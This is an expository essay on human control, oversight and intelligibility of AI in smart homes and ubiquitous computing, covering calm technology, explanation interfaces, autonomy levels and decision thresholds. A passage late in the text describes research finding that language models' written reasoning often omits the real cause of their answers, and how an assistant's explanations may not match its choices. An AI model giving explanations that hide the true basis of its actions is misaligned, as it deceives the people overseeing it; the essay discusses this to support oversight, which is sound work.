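# Human intervention, control and oversight of AI systems in ubiquitous computing

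## What ubiquitous computing is and why overseeing it is hard

Ubiquitous computing, also called pervasive computing, means building computers into everyday objects and places instead of confining them to machines that people sit down to use. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), coined the term in 1988 and explained it to general readers three years later in *The Computer for the 21st Century*. The article compares computers to electric motors. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Then motors became small and cheap enough to put inside each tool, and people stopped noticing them. The shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, none of which a driver has reason to think about. Weiser expected the same to happen with computers. He estimated that there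 would be hundreds in each room by counting the things that carry writing, such as labels, notes, book spines and wall boards.

A living room might have a motion sensor that runs the ceiling light, a thermostat that learns from past settings, a motorised blind, a loudspeaker with a microphone, a robot vacuum cleaner and a camera facing the door. Two adults and a child live there, and a friend is visiting. None of the four is sitting at a computer, and the friend may not know about the camera. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) describes a shift from mainframes, each shared by many people, to personal computers, each used by one person, and then to a coming era in which many computers would share each person. Weiser and Brown wrote that it was already easy to find 40 microprocessors in a middle-class American home, though people mostly used them one at a time.

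Forty devices that all demanded attention would be unbearable, so Weiser and Brown proposed calm technology, which stays at the edge of a person's attention and moves to the centre when there is a reason. Their everyday example is a car engine, which drivers do not listen to until it makes an odd noise. They also described the artist Natalie Jeremijenko's Dangling String, eight feet of plastic hung from a small motor in the ceiling. Traffic on the office network twitched the motor, so a busy network made the string whirl loudly enough for people in nearby offices to hear. Calm technology has to remain noticeable, because Weiser and Brown wanted people to stay "serene and in control" and held that a person takes control of something by bringing it from the edge of attention to the centre.

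The related ideal of ambient intelligence puts more emphasis on anticipation. Eli Zelkha and his team at Palo Alto Ventures coined the term in the late 1990s while doing work for the electronics company Philips. It describes surroundings that recognise who is present, adapt to them and use past behaviour to predict what they will want.

### From sensing to action

Early computers stayed in one office or on one factory floor and, as the Interaction Design Foundation's *Context-Aware Computing* points out, did not need to adapt to different surroundings. Devices in a living room or a pocket do need to adapt. Context awareness is the ability to detect circumstances and adjust to them. Schmidt's 2000 paper *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context* lists six elements of context: the device itself, the time, the users, the physical surroundings, the other people present, and the task.

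Schmidt also defined implicit interaction, in which a system takes as input something a person does that is not primarily aimed at a computer. His example is a rubbish bin that scans the barcode of whatever is thrown away and adds the product to a suggested shopping list. Similarly, someone who crosses the living room to fetch a book operates the light without meaning to.

One of Schmidt's own rules shows how such behaviour works. It hides the notes on a handheld computer when somebody joins the user and writing has stopped. The device must be on or being touched, the user must not be alone, and the pen must be off the screen. If these conditions hold for three seconds, the device covers the notes with an image, without anyone pressing anything.

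The newcomer's arrival leads to the covered screen through a chain of sensing, inference, decision and physical action, and the devices in the living room follow the same steps. Suppose the friend is alone there, sitting still and reading. The sensor registers no movement, so the software infers that the room is empty. It applies a rule that the lights go off after ten minutes, and a relay cuts the current. She can intervene at any step. She can wave an arm so that the sensor registers movement, tell the system that the room is occupied if it accepts such input, lengthen the delay for the evening, or use the wall switch.

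Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes similar options for a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, tell the car to change direction at a greater distance for this manoeuvre only, or trigger each change of direction herself with a button. The right option depends on which part of the system has failed. A dirty camera and software that cannot interpret the camera's images can cause the same error, and Herrmann argues that the driver should be able to tell them apart. This requires intelligibility, the ability of a system to show people what information it has, how it obtained that information and how it is acting on it.

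Some wrong inferences originate in the system's design. In Schmidt's design procedure, the designer lists the conditions that matter, sets the accuracy and update rate each one needs, and looks for a suitable sensor. If the sensor costs too much or none exists, the designer drops the condition. The system therefore has only partial information about the room. Movement is easier and cheaper to sense than presence, so the friend is left in a dark room. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) argues that people should be able to intervene mainly because they can make up for circumstances that an automated system cannot foresee.

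### Control, oversight, intervention and reconfiguration

Control is the ability to start, limit, redirect or end what a system does. Anyone who can reach the wall switch, for example, has control of the light. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) take almost the same definition from research on company boards, a field that has long been unclear about what the word means.

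Oversight takes more organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. An organisation has to designate people for this role, train them and give them a place in its structure, often in several layers. By that standard, nobody oversees the living room, because the two adults use its devices and control some of them but neither has the job of monitoring them.

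Manheim and Homewood instead hold that control works before or during operation and prevents failures, while oversight either reviews what has happened or belongs to policy and governance. If someone watches a delivery robot live and halts it, they would call that control, while Gaube and colleagues would call it oversight. The practical difference is small, since Manheim and Homewood also hold that oversight can prevent harm only where someone has control. Gaube and colleagues warn that without control, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and everyone else has the illusion that a human is in charge.

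An intervention is an exceptional, temporary change that a person makes to a running automated process, after which the automation resumes. Reconfiguration is a lasting change to a system's rules, settings or learned model. Herrmann illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine. A knob on the machine adds water for a single cup, and the next cup is made with the usual amounts. If the knob also changed every later cup, the person turning it would reconfigure the machine for the whole office, perhaps without noticing. Similarly, keeping the living-room light on tonight is an intervention, while changing its timer is a reconfiguration that affects everyone in the house.

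Two more terms describe a person's relation to the chain. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in every decision, so the blind doesn't move until somebody agrees. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed.

Neither putting a person in the loop nor putting one on the loop guarantees effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe people in the loop who only approve decisions a computer has already made, in systems whose designers never meant human judgement to affect the outcome. Herrmann adds that European Union guidelines accept that intervening in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. Schmidt and Herrmann use the example of airline pilots to show that people on the loop find it hard to monitor an automatic system for a long time and then react in a crisis. Some designs fall between the two and vary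 the human share of the decisions with the situation. Manheim and Homewood think these could work where a person can understand what is going on and judge it quickly enough.

### Why methods made for one operator fit badly

Much of the research on supervising automation comes from aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Operators there typically have training, instruments, authority and shifts dedicated to monitoring, none of which a living room provides.

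The most obvious obstacle is the number of devices. Schmidt and Herrmann use the term granularity of control for the number of actions a person needs to get the desired result. A driver who parks by hand assesses and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, the driver only chooses the space and starts the procedure, and with an autonomous car the driver just gets out. Nobody could give a houseful of devices the constant attention that parking by hand requires, and Schmidt and Herrmann conclude that fine-grained control is no longer viable in such surroundings. Herrmann likewise argues that residents of smart homes will have neither the capacity nor the time to follow every process in detail. Weiser had already run into the problem when considering how to install new software. He thought it would certainly be impossible to shut down all the computers in a room, and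 perhaps impossible to find them all. This is also a safety problem, because people can't stop a device they can't find.

Another difficulty is that oversight takes attention. *Peripheral Interaction*, a paper on interfaces that people can use at the edge of their attention, starts from the observation that keyboards and touch screens typically require focus, which makes them hard to fit into everyday routines. A phone app with a page of settings for every lamp and blind gives residents control, but it also puts them back in front of a screen that needs their focus.

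An interface designed for one operator is also designed for one set of wishes. In a living room, the light that one adult reads by may keep a child awake, and whoever changes the thermostat changes it for everyone. A visiting friend has no say. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person who hands a task to a system from the people the system affects. Those affected may never have delegated anything, and Zhu and Cai argue that they need their own channels for notice, for contesting what happened and for remedy. Weiser worried about the same people's privacy. He warned that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room, and that employers, officials and marketing firms could misuse the information that makes such computers convenient. He trusted cryptography to prevent these abuses. Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing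 a camera's recordings, but it doesn't protect a guest from a host who owns the camera.

Finally, these systems act on physical objects, so their mistakes can be hard to undo. A person can delete a bad paragraph, but stopping a vacuum cleaner won't repair the lamp it has pulled off a table by its cable. Zhu and Cai list the problems that physical systems add to those of software: uncertain sensing, movement errors, wear, and consequences that can't always be reset. Schmidt and Herrmann acknowledge that literally reversing an action may be impossible even when its effects can be remedied. A person may therefore need to intervene before the system acts, when they have seen nothing yet.

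### Out of sight, or open to supervision

Most of this difficulty comes from a conflict between two aims. A ubiquitous computing system succeeds when people can forget about it, but they can supervise it only if they notice that something is going wrong, have some idea what the system was doing, and can reach a control. Schmidt and Herrmann call this the feedback dilemma, in which a calm environment keeps demands on attention low while feedback has to draw attention to unexpected behaviour.

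According to Manheim and Homewood, control depends either on limits that someone has defined beforehand or on immediate human judgement. Predefined limits are enough for a fuel injection pump, because engineers know the system and the conditions it will operate in, but household life is much harder to specify. Immediate judgement requires the attention that calm technology is meant to leave free.

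Weiser and Brown argue that the individual, not the environment, should control what moves between the edge and the centre of attention. This works well for an engine, because a failing engine makes a noise even though nobody designed it to. A thermostat that has wrongly inferred that the family is asleep gives no such sign unless a designer adds one, and a home with forty added signs would not be calm. The Dangling String showed only the volume of network traffic, not what the traffic was.

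Schmidt and Herrmann propose instead to make intervention rare, quick to start and quick to end, with unobtrusive feedback in between. This seems more workable for a house full of devices, but so far it is supported mostly by argument. They derived their design principles from older rules for interface design, and Herrmann reports that no empirical studies have yet established what an interface for intervention requires. He is surely right that permanent suspicion is no substitute, because users who distrust a system more than its reliability warrants create extra work for themselves and worsen overall performance.

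### From fixed rules to language models

Anyone who can read Schmidt's notepad rule knows in advance when the notes will disappear. Assistants built on large language models, which are trained on text and generate it, can act without such a rule. Zhu and Cai describe how surrounding software now turns a model's output into action by calling a program, operating an interface or moving a physical instrument. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a proposed driver layer through which such assistants could discover and operate many kinds of programmable device. A resident might then ask for the room to be "cosy" and leave the model to choose the settings for the light, the blind and the heating. No designer has written down those choices beforehand, so nobody can look them up. However, the friend with the book could simply tell the assistant that she is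 still there.

It also becomes harder to tell what has been reconfigured. Zhu and Cai treat an assistant as a configured system with four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the harness (the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions), E is the environment the model acts in, and U is the person or institution that delegates authority. Changing the available commands or the feedback the model receives can alter the results even if the model stays the same. A manufacturer's update could therefore change how the devices in a living room behave without any resident touching a setting. Developers can also build human control into the harness through approval steps, limits on which devices the model may operate, and a record of every command.

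Zhu and Cai reviewed research and technical specifications available up to 31 August 2026. They found better evidence that these systems can operate more things than evidence that they finish tasks reliably, recover from errors or stay within their authority. Their critical review covers selected examples and reports success rates on particular benchmarks, but gives no pooled estimate for the field. Homes are not its subject, but its warning that a takeover button does not prove anyone has effective control also applies to a living room.

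## How a system shows what it senses, infers and does

The friend sitting in the dark living room has several ways to get the light back, but to choose sensibly among them she needs to know why it went out. *Intelligibility and Accountability*, a 2001 paper by Bellotti and Edwards at Xerox PARC, set out what a system would have to show her. It started from the problem that people improvise and act on intentions, moods, dislikes and misunderstandings, which no sensor registers. Bellotti and Edwards doubted that software could infer them. Asking people to keep the system informed doesn't help much, because they forget to update even settings that rarely change, such as whose calls they will accept.

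Devices can act alone in narrowly defined physical conditions, but even this takes a great deal of engineering. The Boeing 777, which can more or less fly itself, took 10,000 people in 238 design teams four years to complete. In homes, offices and meeting rooms, Bellotti and Edwards argued, the system must be able to defer to the people present. Those people can decide well only if the system is intelligible, meaning that it shows them what it knows, what it is doing and why.

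### What a thermostat makes visible

An air conditioner can measure the temperature of a room but can't detect when the people in it are too hot. Somebody who has just come back from a run may find her usual setting stifling, and two people in the same house may keep turning the dial in opposite directions. Bellotti and Edwards point out that this is why heaters and air conditioners have thermostats within easy reach. A typical thermostat also displays the temperature it is set to maintain. If the setting is reasonable and the room is still hot, a user with a rough idea of how the system works can infer that something is wrong with the cooling, even if she has no engineering knowledge.

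If the thermostat had no display, or nobody knew where it was, the cooling might still work well, but she could no longer tell whether a setting was wrong or the machine was broken. PEPYS, a system at the EuroPARC research laboratory, was opaque in a more troubling way. It recorded what the staff did and inferred their activities, often wrongly, without giving them immediate feedback. Bellotti was surprised to learn that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

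Bellotti and Edwards proposed four design principles:

1. Inform people of what the system can currently do and how it has interpreted the situation.
2. Give feedback. This includes feedforward, which shows what will happen if a person does something, and confirmation of what she is doing and has done.
3. Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, particularly when they share restricted information.
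4. Give people control over actions that affect them, whether the system or another person takes those actions, and especially where interests conflict.

They did not mean these as fixed rules, but they wanted any designer who leaves one out to do so deliberately, for a reason such as response time. The principle of disclosure mainly serves accountability between people, which matters most in shared spaces. They listed four things people need to know about their personal information: whether the system has captured any, what it does with the information, who or what can access it, and what purpose it serves.

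Desktop computers already show users what the system is doing. A flashing cursor shows where the next letter will go, a progress bar shows that a job is under way, and a dialog box lets the user confirm or cancel an irreversible step. Designers invented each of these to solve a problem that early users had. Bellotti and Edwards expected the same problems to return once computing moved off the screen, because users would no longer have cues such as the cursor and the progress bar.

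### Software cut off from its own inferences

The essay was a reply to a framework by Anind Dey, Daniel Salber and Gregory Abowd that made context-aware software easier to build. It divides the work among reusable components. "Widgets" handle the sensors, "interpreters" turn readings into conclusions, and "aggregators" collect the system's information about a person or place. The application, which acts for people, receives only the result. In the living room, the lighting application would receive the word "empty" and switch off the lamp.

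This lets a programmer write a lighting application without knowing anything about motion sensors. Bellotti and Edwards objected that the application then can't explain its behavior to users. It has no record that "empty" came from a sensor that detects only movement, so it can't tell the friend with the book. Their example was software that automatically shares notes among people at a conference. Participants may want to know whether it finds recipients by infrared light, which needs a line of sight, or by radio, which needs only proximity. That detail is in a component that the application's designer is supposed to leave alone.

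The objection is right, but it is compatible with modular software. Bellotti and Edwards valued the separation of components as engineering practice, and asked that designers be free to access the components' internals and expose the reasons for their behaviour. Later work partly achieved this. According to Vermeulen's doctoral dissertation on intelligibility and control in ubiquitous computing, Dey and Newberger extended the original toolkit in 2009 so that designers could connect displays and controls to an application's internal logic. Someone still has to do that work for every component, which is harder when the sensor, the hub and the lamp come from three manufacturers.

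Bellotti and Edwards also predicted that systems relying on elaborate machine interpretation of simple data were "destined to fail". Such systems are now common, however, and the practical problem is to explain them.

### Why, why not, what if, how certain

A person can ask several kinds of question about the same event. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes Laksa, a prototype that answers nine kinds. The table applies them to the living-room light.

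| Question | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The current conclusion | The room is empty |
| Why? | The conditions that led to it | No movement for ten minutes |
| Why not? | What was missing for a different conclusion | "Occupied" requires movement, and the sensor registered none |
| How to? | What generally produces a given conclusion | Any movement within range counts as occupancy |
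| What if? | The result under other conditions | With a delay of thirty minutes, the light would still be on |
| Inputs | The details that affect the conclusion | The motion sensor and the clock |
| Outputs | The conclusions that are possible | Empty or occupied |
| Certainty | How much confidence the conclusion deserves | Low, because people can sit still |
| Description | What the terms mean | "Empty" means "no recent movement" |

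The last row may be the most useful to the friend, because once she learns what the system classifies as "empty", she can predict its next mistake.

Laksa tells friends, relatives and colleagues whether someone is available. It combines the person's place, motion, surrounding sound, phone ringer and calendar with the identity of whoever is asking. Its explanations vary with how it reaches each conclusion. It infers availability from rules, so it answers "why" by listing the conditions that applied. For place, it draws two circles on a map, one for the phone's estimated position and one for the area the user has labelled "Office". If the circles overlap, the phone is at the office. It infers motion using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the accelerometer's readings, and shows a drawing of the phone with the angle or vigour at which the answer would change.

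Sound is harder. Laksa uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every feature of a recording as a separate piece of evidence. To decide between talking and music, such a classifier in effect adds up terms:

log [P(talking | x) / P(music | x)] = log [P(talking) / P(music)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | talking) / P(xᵢ | music)]

Here x is the whole set of measured features and xᵢ is one of them, such as the volume or the share of silence. A positive term favours talking and a negative one favours music. Lim and Dey show this evidence as bars pointing in opposite directions, so a user can see, for instance, that only the fluctuation in pitch favoured talking while almost every other feature favoured music.

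Lim and Dey gave technical sound features plainer names, changing "spectral entropy" to "pitch pureness" and "low-energy frame rate" to "periods of silence". They also left out some features to keep the explanations concise, accepting that this might make them less complete. In one of their own examples, the features hidden from the user were among the strongest evidence for music, so the user could tell that something counted heavily but not what it was.

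Lim and Dey tested Laksa with participants who walked around a university campus with an experimenter and used it to understand staged incidents, such as a phone ringing loudly in a library. Participants used the explanations differently depending on what they wanted to find out. Some struggled because they lacked background knowledge or approached the problem in an unhelpful way. The prototype ran on a tablet and the experimenter prompted people to explore it, so the study is better evidence of how to design explanations than of how often people would ask for them in daily life.

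In an earlier controlled experiment, reported in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of automatically generated explanation and tested how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not acted in some other way led to lower understanding, although participants still performed adequately. This favours "why" explanations as the default, but users still need "why not" explanations when a system doesn't act, such as when a heater fails to come on.

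### When an explanation does harm

A system can show users how certain it is. A phone map, for example, draws a blue circle around the user's position that grows as the estimate gets worse. In 2011 Lim and Dey published a second study of explanations, a large controlled experiment with one application that sensed location and another that sensed sound. According to Vermeulen's summary, explanations helped when an application was highly certain, but harmed users' impression of it when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty.

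Suppose the living-room light correctly stays on, and a small panel reports a 55 per cent chance that somebody is in the room. The friend would have been content without the panel, but now she learns that the system was nearly guessing and thinks less of it. Her lower opinion may be the more accurate one, since a system that is right by a narrow margin today will often be wrong later. That is a reason to show the number if the aim is oversight, though a manufacturer might conclude that the number should be hidden. The experiment shows that users like a system less when it displays low confidence, so designers who judge explanations by user satisfaction alone will be tempted to leave out the warnings people need most.

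Other studies that Vermeulen reviews suggest that explanations have limits. People have little interest in studying how a system works for its own sake, their existing ideas about it can be hard to change, and too much detail easily confuses them. Commercial services give very short reasons, such as Gmail's note that it marked a message as important "because of the sender". Vermeulen doubts that this would work for more autonomous systems, because recommendation services mostly suggest things, while a smart home acts. Users can easily ignore a poor film recommendation, but if the heating has gone off, a phrase like "because of your habits" doesn't give them enough information to fix it.

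### Before, during and after an action

When a system shows information matters as much as what it shows. Vermeulen uses a model by the design researcher Donald Norman, in which a person forms a goal, plans and performs an action, then perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal. When a system acts by itself, this order is reversed. The person has to notice what happened, make sense of it and decide whether she wanted it before she forms the goal of overriding it and looks for a way to do so. Vermeulen proposes a technique for each stage.

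The Feedforward Torch, which combines a smartphone, a small projector and a laser pointer, shows people the result of an action before they take it. When a person points it at an unfamiliar switch, it projects a picture or animation of what the switch does. Seven people aged 28 to 40 tried it on three tasks at a university: turning on a television that was wired to a timer, topping up a payment card at a terminal, and preparing a lecture hall with a projector, a screen and dimmable lights. All seven finished the tasks, and several said they could not have done so without the device or other help. They strongly preferred pictures to text, and valued animation most when an effect was delayed or out of sight. Opinions on the projector were mixed, partly because people worried about privacy.

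An experimenter standing behind each participant secretly chose what the torch displayed, so the study tested whether the information was useful, not whether a device could produce it. The study had no comparison group, and none of its three tasks involved a system that acted on its own. Vermeulen expects the idea to work with such systems too, but notes that the device would have to show its preview without being asked, because people can't point at an action they don't know is coming.

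Vermeulen proposes slow-motion feedback while a system is acting, because computers can act faster than people can notice. In Vermeulen's example, a museum dims its lights whenever a film starts. A projector draws a line that moves slowly along the wall from the film towards each of four lamps, with a label showing that the lights will go off. The lamps dim only when the line reaches them, and a visitor can choose "cancel" until then. Gmail similarly holds back a sent message for 5 to 30 seconds so that the writer can cancel it.

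Vermeulen describes the opportunity to intervene in terms of time and level of detail. If an action starts at t₀ and ends at t₁, the person has at most t₁ − t₀ to intervene, and only if the level of detail d is above d₀, the level at which she receives no information. Delaying an action therefore doesn't help unless the system also informs the person early enough to react. If the museum waited eight seconds but gave the first sign after seven, visitors would have one second to react.

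Slowing down delays correct actions as well as mistaken ones. People can wait for the lights to dim before a film, but a light at the top of a staircase should come on at once, and so should anything that prevents an injury. Slow-motion feedback therefore suits actions that are not urgent but would be annoying or hard to reverse.

After a system acts, a person can ask about what it did. Vermeulen and colleagues built PervasiveCrystal, which answers "why" and "why not" questions using the rules that govern a room. Someone who asks why the lights went out can turn them on again from the same place, or open a panel to adjust the brightness or pick a different lamp. Because the controls come with the answer, people don't have to look for the switch after learning what went wrong.

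### Informing people without wearing them out

All of these techniques require attention, which raises Schmidt and Herrmann's feedback dilemma again. Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, quotes a blunt version of the problem: "If machines are controlled, then they are not calm any more." The quotation comes from the paper that coined "technology paternalism", a term for machines that act on people's behalf and may leave them no way to overrule the action.

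Weiser and Brown held that a technology can be calming because it puts more detail at the edge of attention. For example, a video call conveys posture and facial expressions that a telephone call doesn't, yet it doesn't feel like more work. On this view, the amount of information matters less than whether people can take it in without concentrating on it.

Most remedies follow from that idea. IxDF's *Calm Computing*, a teaching page, recommends soft changes of light, quiet indicators, gentle animation and vibration instead of pop-ups and loud alerts, with details appearing only when a person shows interest. Sound can also inform people quietly, but the information itself may still upset them. Bellotti and Edwards describe a system at Apple that played sounds whenever somebody opened the shared folders on a colleague's computer. Some people were disturbed to hear how often strangers looked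 through their files, and a few felt invaded.

Peripheral signals can also be too easy to miss. Vermeulen retells Norman's account of a cruise ship whose satellite antenna failed. The navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from its last known location, speed and course, and marked the change with the letters "DR" on the captain's display. The captain didn't notice the letters, and the ship had an accident.

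Summaries reduce what people have to read, and explanations on request take no attention until somebody asks. Both suit a busy household, but they depend on a person first noticing that there is something to ask about. Parents who don't know that the nursery heating went off at midnight have no reason to open the "why" menu. The system therefore has to alert people, unprompted, whenever it does something they may need to correct, but it can leave the explanation until they ask.

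If the lamp faded over fifteen seconds instead of going out at once, it would warn the friend with the book at the edge of her attention and give her time to wave an arm. Vermeulen suggests something similar for a home where lights come on late at night while someone is asleep on the couch. The lights could brighten slowly, so that the person coming in can cancel them with a click of the switch.

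This works because people can already see what a lamp does, whereas a designer has to add a signal to show that a camera is recording or what a thermostat has inferred. Norman praises the Nest, a thermostat that learns from its users, for continually explaining what it is doing. But Vermeulen reports that field research by Yang and Newman found its users had important problems understanding and controlling it. The remedies are sensible, but they are based far more on design experience than on measurements of whether people in real homes notice mistakes sooner.

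### Explaining sensor data and language models

Recent research has moved from rules to learned models, which are harder to put into words. XAI for U (2026) is a workshop on explainable AI for wearable and ubiquitous computing, scheduled for October 2026 in Shanghai, and its call for papers suggests what researchers consider unsolved. One topic is how to explain models that work on several streams of sensor data over time. A smartwatch that classifies its wearer as asleep may draw on thousands of readings of movement and pulse, and a chart of the ones that mattered most would mean little to the wearer. Another topic is how to explain whole processing chains, from cleaning the data and cutting it into segments to classifying the result, instead of single models. Bellotti and Edwards asked for something close to this in 2001. Explaining the whole chain matters because every later component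 will process an early error as if it were valid input.

Another topic in the call is faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what produced the result. This is hardly a concern with PervasiveCrystal, because its "why" answers come from the same rules that switched off the lights. Laksa's bars are simplified, but they come from the classifier's own calculation. The call also invites work on language models that generate or phrase explanations, which can be less closely tied to what produced the result. If a model only rephrases a logged rule, anyone can check its sentence against the log, but when it explains an action it chose itself, the explanation is also generated text and may not match how it made the choice.

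Experiments show that such text can leave out the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) inserted hints to the answers into test questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, and exam questions are very different from household devices, so the percentages don't apply to home assistants, but the method does. Suppose that a resident asks for a "cosy" room, and the assistant lowers the blind and explains that evening light is soothing. The cause might instead be an old note in its memory about glare on the television. A log of commands would show that the blind came down, but not why. Someone could test the explanation by deleting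 the note and repeating the request. If the blind now stays up, the note made the difference, and the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. This test answers the "what if" question by running the system under changed conditions instead of asking it. Few residents would do this for a blind, so developers and independent testers have to do the checking before the assistant gets access to anything more important.

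## When the system should act, ask or wait

If a system fades a lamp slowly before switching it off, someone who is still reading has time to object, but the system has already decided to act. It could instead ask whether anyone is in the room, or wait until somebody uses the switch. Acting risks a mistake, and asking takes up people's attention. If the system only ever waits, people keep doing the work it was meant to take over.

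### Three levels of autonomy

Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey compared three ways of dividing this work in a 2003 study of mobile phone applications. Nova (2007) quotes their definitions in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*. With personalisation, users specify in advance how an application should behave in a given situation. With passive context-awareness, the application presents what it has sensed and the user decides what to change. With active context-awareness, the application changes its own behaviour based on what it senses. In the living-room example, a resident using personalisation would set the light's timer herself. A passive system would show her that nothing has moved for ten minutes, and an active one would switch the light off.

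*Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices* (Dey and Häkkilä, 2008) reports that the study's researchers presented the same set of real and hypothetical applications to three groups of participants, at a different level for each group. Participants reported daily how they would have used each application that day, whether it would have been useful and what reservations they had. The researchers interviewed them at the end.

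Barkhuus and Dey had expected people to prefer personalisation. Participants in the passive and active groups felt less in control than those who chose their own settings, but they liked their applications better. The researchers concluded that people accept a good deal of autonomy from an application as long as its usefulness outweighs the loss of control. Dey and Häkkilä compare this to the way most mobile phone owners accept the drawback of being reachable anywhere and at any time.

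The result comes from what Barkhuus calls "pre-prototype technology" in a summary of her thesis. People can imagine the convenience of a light that switches itself off more easily than the annoyance of repeatedly being left in the dark. One of the study's conclusions, as Nova reports them, is that users who like active services at first may become frustrated and turn them off. Participants also worried about how they would find out that an application was doing something for them, and they expected several applications to interrupt them at once.

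### Autonomy that people can adjust

Under adjustable autonomy, the division of decisions between people and a house's software can change with the person, the task or the place. Ball, Callaghan and Gardner argued for this approach in 2010 for homes that provide health care, in *Achieving Human-Agent Teamwork In eHealth Based Pervasive Intelligent Environments*.

The research started from two kinds of existing system. In some, residents did all the programming, for example by joining virtual jigsaw pieces that stood for devices, or by demonstrating what they wanted so that software could turn it into rules. Others, such as the iDorm at the University of Essex, programmed themselves. The iDorm monitored how its user operated the devices, generated rules from this, and followed them until the user began overriding them by hand.

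Ball and colleagues found a weakness in each approach. A system that programs itself has to guess what people want, and when it guesses wrongly, nobody can tell it directly what was wrong or why. A system that residents program works only if they are willing and able to program it, and some people with severe illnesses or disabilities can't operate the controls. The same person may also need to program the system in one place and have it program itself in another. Ball and colleagues give the example of Simon, a visually impaired student who needs at least 650 lux of light to read. He programs the lighting at home but isn't allowed to in a library study room, so his phone has to choose from the lights available there to recreate the conditions he set at home.

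Ball and colleagues proposed a software agent that works with the user as a team, so that each can ask the other for help. For instance, the agent would ask Simon if the library had too few sensors for it to make a sensible choice. They had completed only the design phase when they published, so they support the idea with argument and a scenario, not a trial. They also don't say how an agent should decide when to ask.

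### Which household tasks people would hand over

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would want over a household robot. Participants watched a 90-second video of a wheeled robot at work and then read descriptions of four versions. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores without a command. The second learned from the user's demonstrations and let the user take over with a controller. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth.

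For each version, participants answered six questions about their sense of agency, meaning their feeling of control over their actions and the consequences. The answers ran from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues fitted this model to the averages:

agency = 3.365 − 0.865a − 1.996t + 0.980at + 1.250r

Here a is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, t is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and r is 1 if the user trusts that third party. Each is otherwise 0.

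| Robot | Who determines what it does | Predicted agency |
|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | The user, directly | 3.4 |
| User-programmed | The user, through demonstrations | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Remotely operated | A professional | 1.4, or 2.6 with full trust |

Involving a third party reduced the sense of agency more than autonomy did. Whether the third party was a manufacturer or a person with a remote control made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act by itself and still preserve its user's sense of agency if the user has programmed it. This is a reasonable conclusion from the differences between the robots, although 2.5 is below the midpoint of the scale.

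Participants also ranked the four robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they had programmed. More than a third raised concerns about trust or security, such as a stranger seeing their parcels. One participant would accept a remote operator for the plants only if the operator was also a "plant person".

When the task was to feed the dog or play a board game with an ill mother, most participants wanted to operate the robot themselves. They disagreed about the next best option, and 43 per cent preferred a robot they had programmed to one that a professional operated. When the task was to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or fetch prescribed medicine, participants overwhelmingly chose to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

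The 21 participants, 18 of them women, were all between 18 and 34, and none used the robots they were judging. Some doubted their own ability to steer a robot well, which matters if the task is preparing a snack that could make a child ill. The four versions did not include one that would do the work itself but ask before a risky step. Such a robot might have appealed to people who wanted help with the snack but still wanted to choose the ingredients.

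### Calculating whether to ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that chose between acting, asking and waiting. LookOut examined every email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz's team at Microsoft Research had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in.

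The choice depends on the probability that the action is wanted and on what is at stake if the guess is wrong. Horvitz assigns a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wanted the action or didn't. Two differences between these values are enough for a simpler version. Let p be the probability that the action is wanted, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the harm of acting if it isn't. If waiting counts as zero, then:

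value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C

Setting this equal to zero gives the threshold. Acting is better than waiting when p is greater than C / (C + B).

Asking adds a third option. Let q be the cost of the question, including the interruption. If the person always answers correctly, a wanted action goes ahead and an unwanted one doesn't, so:

value of asking = pB − q

As an illustration, suppose that a system is 95 per cent sure that a resident wants something done, that the benefit of doing it is 1 and that the burden of a question is 0.1. The harm from a mistake might be 1 if the system switches on a light and 99 if it unlocks the front door.

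| Situation | Acting | Asking | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, C = 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | Act |
| Door, C = 99 | −4.00 | 0.85 | 0 | Ask |
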